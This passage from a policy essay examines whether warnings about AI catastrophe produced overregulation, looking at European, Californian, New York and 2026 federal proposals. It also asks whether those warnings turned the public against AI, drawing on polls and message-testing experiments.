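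Under the final law of 2024, companies that offer such models must document them, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. If a company used more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, the law presumes the model carries "systemic risk", and the company must test it, reduce any serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025. The preamble mentions weapons and loss of human control, but also discrimination and disinformation, so the warnings probably influenced this part of the Act to some extent and the rest very little.

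The fear of overregulation influenced the law too. Late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding rules on general-purpose models with codes of conduct, partly to protect their start-ups. They failed, but the law exempts models developed solely for scientific research and has fewer requirements for most open-source models.

Nobody seems to have measured the effect of these rules on AI research. Europe's slow growth in AI investment is weak evidence of the Act's effect, because Europe was well behind the United States before the Act existed.

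Better evidence comes from Italy, though it concerns a different kind of rule. In spring 2023 the Italian privacy regulator acted against OpenAI, which then blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. More people also began using tools that get around such blocks. A sudden restriction can evidently disrupt useful work, though this one was short and came from concern about personal data.

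### California's SB 1047

The bill that best fits the critics' fears came before the California legislature in 2024. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the organisation that had published the statement on extinction. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and to expensive adaptations of them. Developers would have had to

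- write a safety plan and follow it;
- be able to shut the model down;
- hire an outside auditor every year;
- refrain from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack.

The state could have sued companies that broke these rules.

Ng and LeCun opposed the bill, as did OpenAI, Google, Meta and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had created the image collection behind the deep learning breakthrough of 2012. Ng objected again that it regulated a technology instead of its uses. Li argued in Fortune that the bill could harm academic research even though it did not mention universities. Universities cannot afford to train the largest models, so their researchers depend on companies that let anyone download one, and those companies might stop sharing their models if they could be liable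 for what strangers did with them. She also feared that programmers would avoid building on a model that its developer might have to shut down. Wiener had by then limited the shutdown rule to copies under the developer's own control, which addressed her second concern but not her first.

Other researchers thought that the bill, if anything, did too little. Hinton, Bengio and Russell, writing with the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. More than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies backed it. The bill's supporters among researchers were at least as eminent as those who feared it.

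Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He wrote that the bill could give the public a false sense of security by focusing on the largest models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not consider whether a model was used in a risky setting. This was close to Ng's argument about motors. Because of the veto, nobody can know whether the bill would have made companies stop sharing their models. The veto does show that politicians who heard the warnings also listened to researchers who disagreed with those warnings.

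### The state laws that passed

Newsom asked Li and other experts to advise on a replacement. Their report in June 2025 recommended transparency, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents, and much of this went into SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. The law requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It does not require a licence or an outside audit, or let the state block a model. Its approach resembles what the Stanford panel recommended in 2016.

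New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act. The version that first passed the legislature would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a text much closer to California's before she signed it. The law is due to take effect in January 2027.

Both laws came about in good part because of warnings about catastrophe, and both place only a light burden on companies. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million for each violation. Anthropic, which supported the law, took in about that much every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Companies also have to pay staff to write the plans and reports, but the leading ones were already publishing something similar voluntarily. No study appears to have found an effect on research, though SB 53 has been in force for less than a year.

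These two laws are a small part of what the states have done. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* counted one state AI law in 2016, 49 in 2023 and 131 in 2024. *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*, which counts differently, found 99 in 2024 and 144 in 2025, out of 1,208 bills introduced that year. The most common subject was faked images and recordings. A small company struggling with fifty sets of state rules may have a real grievance, but talk of superintelligence is responsible for very little of it.

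### Washington changes direction

In 2025 the federal government tried to remove AI rules. In May the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate rejected the measure by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump signed an order that sought to curb state rules without Congress, according to HaystackID's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps*. These efforts suggest that the warnings had not frightened Washington into regulating, more than two years after the statement on extinction.

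The proposals before Congress in 2026 became steadily stricter:

| Proposal | Main requirements | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, House draft (June) | Audits of the leading developers twice a year | Blocks state laws on AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, first version (July) | Risk plans, independent audits and incident reports, depending on the developer's size | Sets uniform national standards |
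| Senate draft (September) | A legal duty of care, and government power to block unsafe models | Overrides state AI laws |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (pending in December) | Government evaluations and power to block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards | Leaves stronger state laws in place |
| MONITOR Act (December) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Leaves stronger state laws in place |
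| SAFE AI Act, House draft (December) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to third parties, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Leaves stronger state laws in place |

The details of the June draft come from Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and those of the first FRONTIER Act from Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Safety campaigners were unimpressed at first. One group thought the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Senate draft, described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), was the first proposal in the table to include a power to stop a model's release.

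None of these proposals had become law by 4 December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) reported that the parties were far from agreement and that Trump still opposed regulation. The SAFE AI Act is only a discussion draft. Its three backers, one of them a Republican, had published an outline two weeks earlier (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

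Even so, licensing may have partly arrived without a law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach to new models. It also reports that a White House task force gave the leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. An informal system like this could be worse for research than a statute, because companies cannot easily see its criteria or challenge a decision in court.

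The debate over regulation changed in 2026 after a series of AI incidents. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and a coalition of other groups wrote to Senate leaders to demand binding safety standards. They cited "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and several whistleblowers' accounts before mentioning "plausibly existential" risks. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill that week.

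These events seem to fit Russell's account of how a technology gets into trouble better than Atkinson's. Congress heard warnings for years and passed no general law on advanced AI, then began drafting strict ones within months of real break-ins. The warnings still mattered, because they gave legislators a way to interpret the break-ins and proposals to draw on, including the licences that Altman had suggested in 2023. Without the warnings, Congress might have treated the break-ins as an ordinary computer security problem.

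### Who benefits from the rules?

In his Senate statement, Ng also repeated his charge of regulatory capture, saying that large companies were promoting fear to get licensing or burdensome reporting requirements that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. The economic argument is plausible, since a safety report might cost a company of ten people about as much as a company of ten thousand. Altman's company was also in the lead when he called for licensing.

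Hinton replied that he did not fit the theory, because he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. Musk answered that the risk came from "giant supercomputer clusters that cost billions of dollars", not from "some startup in a garage". SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) quotes both. Musk's point is more useful for judging a law, because legislators can exempt small developers, as SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all did. Exemptions do not fully address Li's worry about academics who depend on large companies' models.

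The companies have also worked hard to fight regulation. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which they would hardly have done if they had expected it to keep out competitors. By May 2025 Altman was telling senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. That year OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a political fund of more than $100 million that opposed strict state AI laws.

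Anthropic is a harder case because it has repeatedly asked for rules. In October 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. Altman, Hassabis and Musk had backed his earlier call for a slowdown. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks had called this plan regulatory capture too.

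Some safety advocates accused Anthropic of the reverse, pushing for a law that was too weak. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent. He suspected that the company had put its business interests ahead of safety. A company can capture regulation with a weak law that keeps out a stronger one, or with a strict law that keeps out its rivals. Amodei's proposal the following month was considerably tougher than the draft, so it is hard to say which kind of capture Anthropic would be guilty of, if either.

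The coalition that wrote to the Senate in September addressed both suspicions by asking that the government, "not AI companies", set the standards. Its members included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, which do not sell AI and so have no AI business to protect from new competitors.

### How much of this is overregulation?

Very little of what had become law by December 2026 resembles the regulation that researchers feared. The American laws that came from fear of catastrophe require paperwork from a few very rich companies. The European rules require more, but they exempt scientific research, and their effects are hard to separate from those of Europe's older weaknesses. The harshest proposals, a moratorium and the form of liability in SB 1047, failed. Some researchers predicted in 2015 that frightened legislators would soon restrict their work, but that did not happen for at least eight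 years.

Regulation could have done harm that nobody has measured. Nobody can count the start-ups that were never founded or the models that companies decided not to share, and lawyers may advise more caution than a law requires. The informal approvals in Washington are also too new to have left much evidence.

The MONITOR Act would be a more serious test. Suppose that government approval delayed each advanced model by three months. If Ng is right that the risk is about 1 in 10 million, patients would wait longer for any medical discoveries those models might lead to, and get practically nothing in return. If the risk is closer to the 5 percent that the median researcher gave in the survey Bengio cited, and inspections removed even a small part of it, the delay would be well worth it. Whether the law is overregulation therefore depends on how large the risk is. Evidence about the law's effects,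 such as how many small developers give up or how long approvals take, could narrow the disagreement, but could not settle it between people whose estimates of the danger differ by a factor of 500,000.

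## Have risk warnings turned the public against AI?

Americans became clearly more hostile to AI between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026. Critics of the risk warnings had predicted a backlash, but they were right about its cause only if talk of catastrophe contributed to it. Americans were also hearing about layoffs, electricity bills and teenagers who confided in chatbots, which could also have made them more hostile.

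### How opinion changed

Two American pollsters, Gallup and Quinnipiac University, have repeatedly asked whether AI does more harm than good.

| Pollster | Date | Share answering "more harm than good" |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 2023 | 40% |
| Gallup | 2025 | 31% |
| Gallup | 2026 | 39% |
| Quinnipiac | April 2025 | 44% |
| Quinnipiac | March 2026 | 55% |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | 53% |

The first three figures come from Gallup (2026). The others come from Quinnipiac University (2025), Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the September survey. Gallup's numbers are lower partly because it lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, as 52 percent did in 2026. Quinnipiac asks about people's day-to-day lives. Both pollsters found a sharp rise within about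 a year, though Gallup's only returned opinion to its 2023 level.

Young adults were the most negative. Nearly half of those aged 18 to 29 told Gallup that AI did more harm than good, according to Semafor. Fortune reported that in a March 2026 NBC News poll, 26 percent of voters viewed AI positively and 46 percent negatively, making it less popular than everything else in the poll except the Democratic Party and Iran.

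People who dislike AI often keep using it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) found that Americans were using AI more while their opinion of it got worse. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 adults, in which 53 percent thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. Of the respondents who had used chatbots, 85 percent found them at least somewhat helpful.

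### What people object to

Jobs come up in nearly every survey. Almost eight in ten Americans told Gallup that AI would reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade, and only 6 percent expected it to create more than it destroyed. Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs* reports a King's College London survey in which most British people also expected a net loss. Computing blamed these results on "the AI doom narrative", by which it meant predictions of unemployment. Much of the argument about whether "doomers" turned the public against AI is confused because the word can mean people who predict extinction or people who predict layoffs.

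The most organised opposition is to data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI runs on. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 65 percent of Americans opposed building one in their community. Texas Scorecard reports that 72 percent cited electricity costs and 64 percent water use. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by September at least 71 percent opposed a local data centre in polls by Gallup and by the Economist and YouGov, and that data centres were less welcome than nuclear power stations. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. Over the summer, the governors of Texas (a Republican) and Pennsylvania (a Democrat), who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict it.

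Many people also doubt that they will share in the economic gains from AI. In Quinnipiac's 2025 survey, 60 percent of Americans with household incomes above $200,000 thought AI would do more good than harm in their daily lives, compared with 38 percent of all Americans. Britons in the King's College survey strongly doubted that the gains would be shared fairly.

Worry about children is also widespread. In a YouGov poll about technology in general, 79 percent of Americans were concerned about its effect on children's development, while 41 percent were concerned that some technology would end the human race. In a five-country survey by the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, 69 percent of parents worried about their child forming a romantic relationship with an AI.

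### Did the warnings come first?

Public hostility to AI fell after extinction warnings became most prominent, which is hard to reconcile with the warnings having done much to turn people against it. Newspapers all over the world reported the statement on extinction in May 2023, and Gallup's figure then fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025. Something else may have lowered it, most obviously that people tried chatbots and liked them, and it might have fallen further without the warnings.

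Lichtenberg reports that three independent trackers found opinion on data centres shifting from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic that February with a warning that "the world is in peril", but his post got only about a million views, far too few to shift opinion in a country of 340 million people.

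A much bigger warning came in September, when Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, and that Americans had long been souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres.

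Quinnipiac asked its harm question in March and again a few weeks after the post, which made this close to a natural experiment. In late September, 73 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their own lives was 53 percent, two points lower than in March. Polls of this size can easily miss a change of two or three points, and an effect might take months to appear. They would probably detect a change as large as the 11-point rise of the year before.

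Fear that AI will end humanity has grown among liberals but not among conservatives. When YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans in April about the possibility that AI would end the human race, 19 percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that concern had since risen from 42 to 61 percent among liberals, while it had barely changed among conservatives, from 45 to 44 percent. Both groups had presumably heard the same warnings, but liberals may have come to dislike AI for other reasons, such as its owners' wealth or their closeness to President Trump, and then found it easier to believe the worst about it. If so, hostility to AI led people to believe the warnings, which is the reverse of what the critics feared.

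### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026 someone attacked Altman's home, and an OpenAI executive blamed "doomer" rhetoric. If warnings of extinction lead to violence, that is a far more serious harm than lost research funding.

The executive's statement was an accusation. OpenAI has an interest in discrediting people who want to restrict it, and it had no special knowledge of the attacker's motive. Investigators and a court should establish that, since they can examine what a suspect wrote and said. Even someone who wrote about extinction might have had other reasons for the attack, or an illness that would have led them to fixate on something else if not AI.

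If the attacker did act from fear of extinction, the attack would show that such warnings can have a terrible effect on one person, and people who issue them would have a strong reason to condemn violence and avoid language that could seem to condone it. But it would not be evidence about the general public, which was mostly objecting to other things. It would also be hard to say whose rhetoric was responsible, since Altman himself had signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

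That same month, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a drive by some AI safety groups to convince the wider public that superintelligence could end civilisation, partly by sponsoring posts and working with online influencers. One eight-week fellowship for such creators required 60 percent of their output to be about AI's effects on society, including subjects such as automation at work.

### What moves people in experiments

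Experiments that give different messages to people chosen at random can separate the effect of a warning from the effects of everything else that happened in the same month, which polls cannot do. Two groups of advocates ran such experiments to find out which messages about AI would get the public to act.

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, planned its trial to help campaigners. In its funding proposal on Manifund, a site where people fund projects, the lab described a "mobilization gap" between the many people who worry about AI and the few who do anything about it. It proposed to show different groups different harms and measure their intentions and their actions, such as signing a petition.

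*Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones*, a March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a randomised, preregistered study of 3,467 British adults, with the analysis planned in advance. Participants read about harms from AI, and researchers measured how willing they were to act. On the study's index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and people were more willing to act on harms that were already happening or that threatened others they felt responsible for.

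The index ranks the harms against one another, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14 percent of readers acted. A low score also does not mean that people were unconcerned, since someone can be quite worried about extinction and see nothing useful to do about it. Reletter's *AI PANIC*, a page about Nirit Weiss-Blatt's newsletter, lists her post on the study under the headline "The Public Isn't Concerned or Mobilized by AI Doomsday Warnings". The headline's claim about mobilization fits the trial better than its claim about concern.

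The Seismic Foundation used a different method and reached a similar result in the United States. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes:

- children
- existential risk
- inequality
- jobs
- mental health
- weapons of mass destruction

They surveyed 1,063 people online on 20 and 21 October 2025 and weighted the answers to match the population by sex, age, region, education and 2024 vote. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the messages, picked at random, and asked which would make the person most and least likely to take action, such as contacting a representative. Each person saw each message about three times. This technique, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything as very important.

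Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues say existential risk did poorly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about a danger unconnected to their own experience. The experiment did not test these explanations, and a simpler one is that many respondents did not believe extinction was likely.

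Because some message has to come last every time, forced choices show which themes are stronger but not whether the weakest has any effect. The scores could have looked the same if all 18 messages had made people furious about AI.

The two experiments gave different results for jobs. In Britain, jobs scored only a little over half as much as the environment, a theme Seismic had not included. The countries, wording and measures also differed. The experiments gave similar results for extinction, and these are slightly embarrassing for advocates who mostly got into the subject because of that risk, so deliberate bias toward that result is unlikely. Still, both groups wanted to find messages that work, and both could use a finding that existing messages had failed as a reason to fund new campaigns.

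Neither experiment measured hostility to AI. Signing a petition for safety rules does not show it, because people who like AI may sign out of a wish for it to go well, and some who detest it may never sign anything. Atkinson feared that the public would stop supporting research, which a question about contacting a representative does not measure.

Search records are consistent with the experiments. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the statement came out in May 2023 but were very low even then. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot.

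Campaigners' experience suggests this too. *Money wins quiet fights* compares PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which more than 1,800 people signed. The comparison favours the petition, since signing takes far less time than marching. But the same post counts more than 800 community groups organising against data centres in 49 states, and nothing comparable exists for extinction risk.

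### Do extinction warnings spill over into other fears?

A warning about extinction could make people more worried about AI in general, even if it did not move them to act. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran three relevant experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, then asked how concerned they were about various dangers.

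The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about present harms such as biased decisions and job losses, which remained the greater worry throughout. Hoes and Gilardi were testing the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present problems, and their result counts against it. The result also gives some reason to doubt that fear of catastrophe greatly increases other worries about AI, because they reported that the older worries persisted, not that they grew. However, a single set of headlines is much less exposure than three years of news.

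Another experiment tested whether people worry more about their jobs if they think powerful AI is near. Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University gave people forecasts that placed "transformative AI" at various dates between 2026 and 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the earlier dates made people slightly more worried but did not significantly change what they thought about government safety nets. Risk warnings often imply that powerful AI is coming soon, so this is a fairly direct test of one way the warnings could make people more afraid of unemployment.

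### How Ng and LeCun restated the fear in 2026

By March 2026 Andrew Ng no longer thought the argument that AI could cause human extinction was the main problem. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he wrote that "doomsayers" had pushed it a couple of years earlier and that "fortunately our community beat it back". He cited a large British study, evidently Social Change Lab's, as evidence that the argument had largely failed. Six months later Coxon's post spread worldwide, so Ng declared victory too early, although the study was about what makes people act, not what they will read.

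He now worried that "the anti-AI coalition" had moved on to more effective messages. He objected to organisations "surveying the public to find whatever messages will turn people against AI", and expected a flood of claims about warfare, the environment, jobs and children. He said that each of these subjects deserved serious attention, and that he respected people who sincerely feared extinction.

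Ng was right about what the advocates were doing. In its proposal, Social Change Lab promised to identify message framings that would increase mobilisation, and Trippenbach and colleagues advised campaigners worried about catastrophe to talk about jobs and children instead. This is awkward for people who say they only want the public to know the truth. But companies and political parties also test their messages, and a well-tested message can be true. Ng wrote that the public's view of data centres' effect on the environment was "far worse than the reality", but his letter contains no figures that readers could use to check this claim.

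The timing is also evidence against him being the cause of the backlash. The number of community groups opposing data centres more than doubled in the first three months of 2026, before campaigners had time to use Social Change Lab's results. People can also see what they pay for electricity without help from an advocacy group.

Ng had also changed his mind about jobs, or at least about how to discuss them. He had once called unemployment the real issue, but now thought fear of it was overblown because companies that had overhired during the pandemic were blaming AI for their layoffs.

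In an interview in May 2026, Yann LeCun said that talk of doom was harming teenagers. The worry is plausible, since teenagers who believe everyone will be dead in ten years have less reason to study or make plans. Richard Smalley had earlier said much the same about nanotechnology and schoolchildren in Texas.

There is little evidence that the warnings have harmed teenagers. In the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey of June 2025, 60 percent of students were concerned that they would struggle to find work in a world with AI, and 57 percent felt daunted by the future. Both figures are high, but the first is about jobs, and people feel daunted by the future for many reasons, including rent, war and the climate. The survey also sampled adults, so it is a poor guide to the teenagers LeCun had in mind. To show that the warnings do harm, researchers would have to follow a large group of teenagers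 over time and find that those who heard more about extinction became more anxious than similar teenagers who heard less. They would also have to rule out the possibility that anxious teenagers were seeking out frightening videos.

Judging by the surveys and search records, parents are more afraid of what chatbots do to their children than of what their children hear about chatbots. LeCun could be right that the warnings harm some teenagers, but that harm may have little to do with the backlash.

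### Weak causes and indirect ones

Extinction warnings appear to be a weak direct cause of the backlash against AI. Hostility fell after the warnings of 2023, rose in early 2026 for other reasons and stayed level after the largest warning. When people explain their objections, they mostly talk about money, work and children. In experiments, messages about extinction are the least likely to make people act.

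But the warnings could have contributed in several indirect ways, such as by making AI seem powerful. Axios' *AI+* (2026) argued in March that when executives such as Altman portray AI as immensely powerful, even dangerous, it helps them raise money but scares their customers. Somebody who doubts that AI will cause extinction may still conclude from the warnings that it could do an accountant's job. Fortune made a similar argument in April, noting that few companies warn so consistently that their own product might destroy civilisation. It cited the NBC poll as a sign that the public had been listening, though the poll does not show why voters disliked AI.

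Warnings may also damage trust in AI companies. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. In the same poll, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about AI agents acting by themselves. Coxon's accusation was about the companies' conduct as much as about the machines. A reader who is unsure whether superintelligence is dangerous could still be appalled that a company would build something its own staff think might kill everyone, and would then have less patience with that company's plans for a data centre.

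Lichtenberg suggests another possibility, which Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein called an availability cascade. In a cascade, a belief spreads because people keep hearing it from one another and so come to find it more plausible. This can happen as easily with a true belief as with a false one. Lichtenberg thinks the anger about data centres had prepared an audience for Coxon, which would explain why earlier and more eminent people had attracted so much less attention. On this account, too, the warning benefited from the backlash more than it contributed to it.

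Finally, people who fear extinction may be running campaigns about other issues, as Ng suspected. Their fear would then contribute to the backlash even if the public never heard about superintelligence.

Existing polls cannot separate these explanations, but an experiment could help. Researchers could give one group a warning about extinction, a second group a cheerful message that AI will soon be able to do almost anything, and a third group an article on an unrelated subject. Half of each group would also read about job losses or electricity bills. The researchers would then ask everyone how much they trusted AI companies, whether they supported AI research and a nearby data centre, and whether they planned to use AI less.

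| How the warnings might work | What the experiment would find |
|---|---|
| They frighten people directly | Support for AI falls after the extinction warning, mainly among people who now think extinction likelier |
| They make AI seem powerful | The cheerful message raises fear about jobs about as much as the warning does |
| They damage trust in the companies | Trust falls after the warning, even among people who do not believe it, and support falls with it |
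| They lend weight to other fears | The article on jobs or bills has a larger effect on people who have also read the warning |
| They have almost no effect | All the groups give similar answers |

The experiment would need about 4,400 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of three percentage points between them. Each group alone would be larger than Social Change Lab's whole trial. Researchers would also have to question the same people again some months later, because an effect that fades in a week cannot explain hostility that has lasted a year.

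Interviews with the same people before and after September 2026 would be even more useful, because they would show the effect of a real warning amid the surrounding arguments and news coverage. If people who heard about Coxon turned against AI more than similar people who did not, the critics would have their first good evidence of a direct effect. Financial records could help test the suspicion about campaigners. Grants from AI safety organisations to groups that fight data centres would support it, particularly if the money arrived before the groups began to grow.
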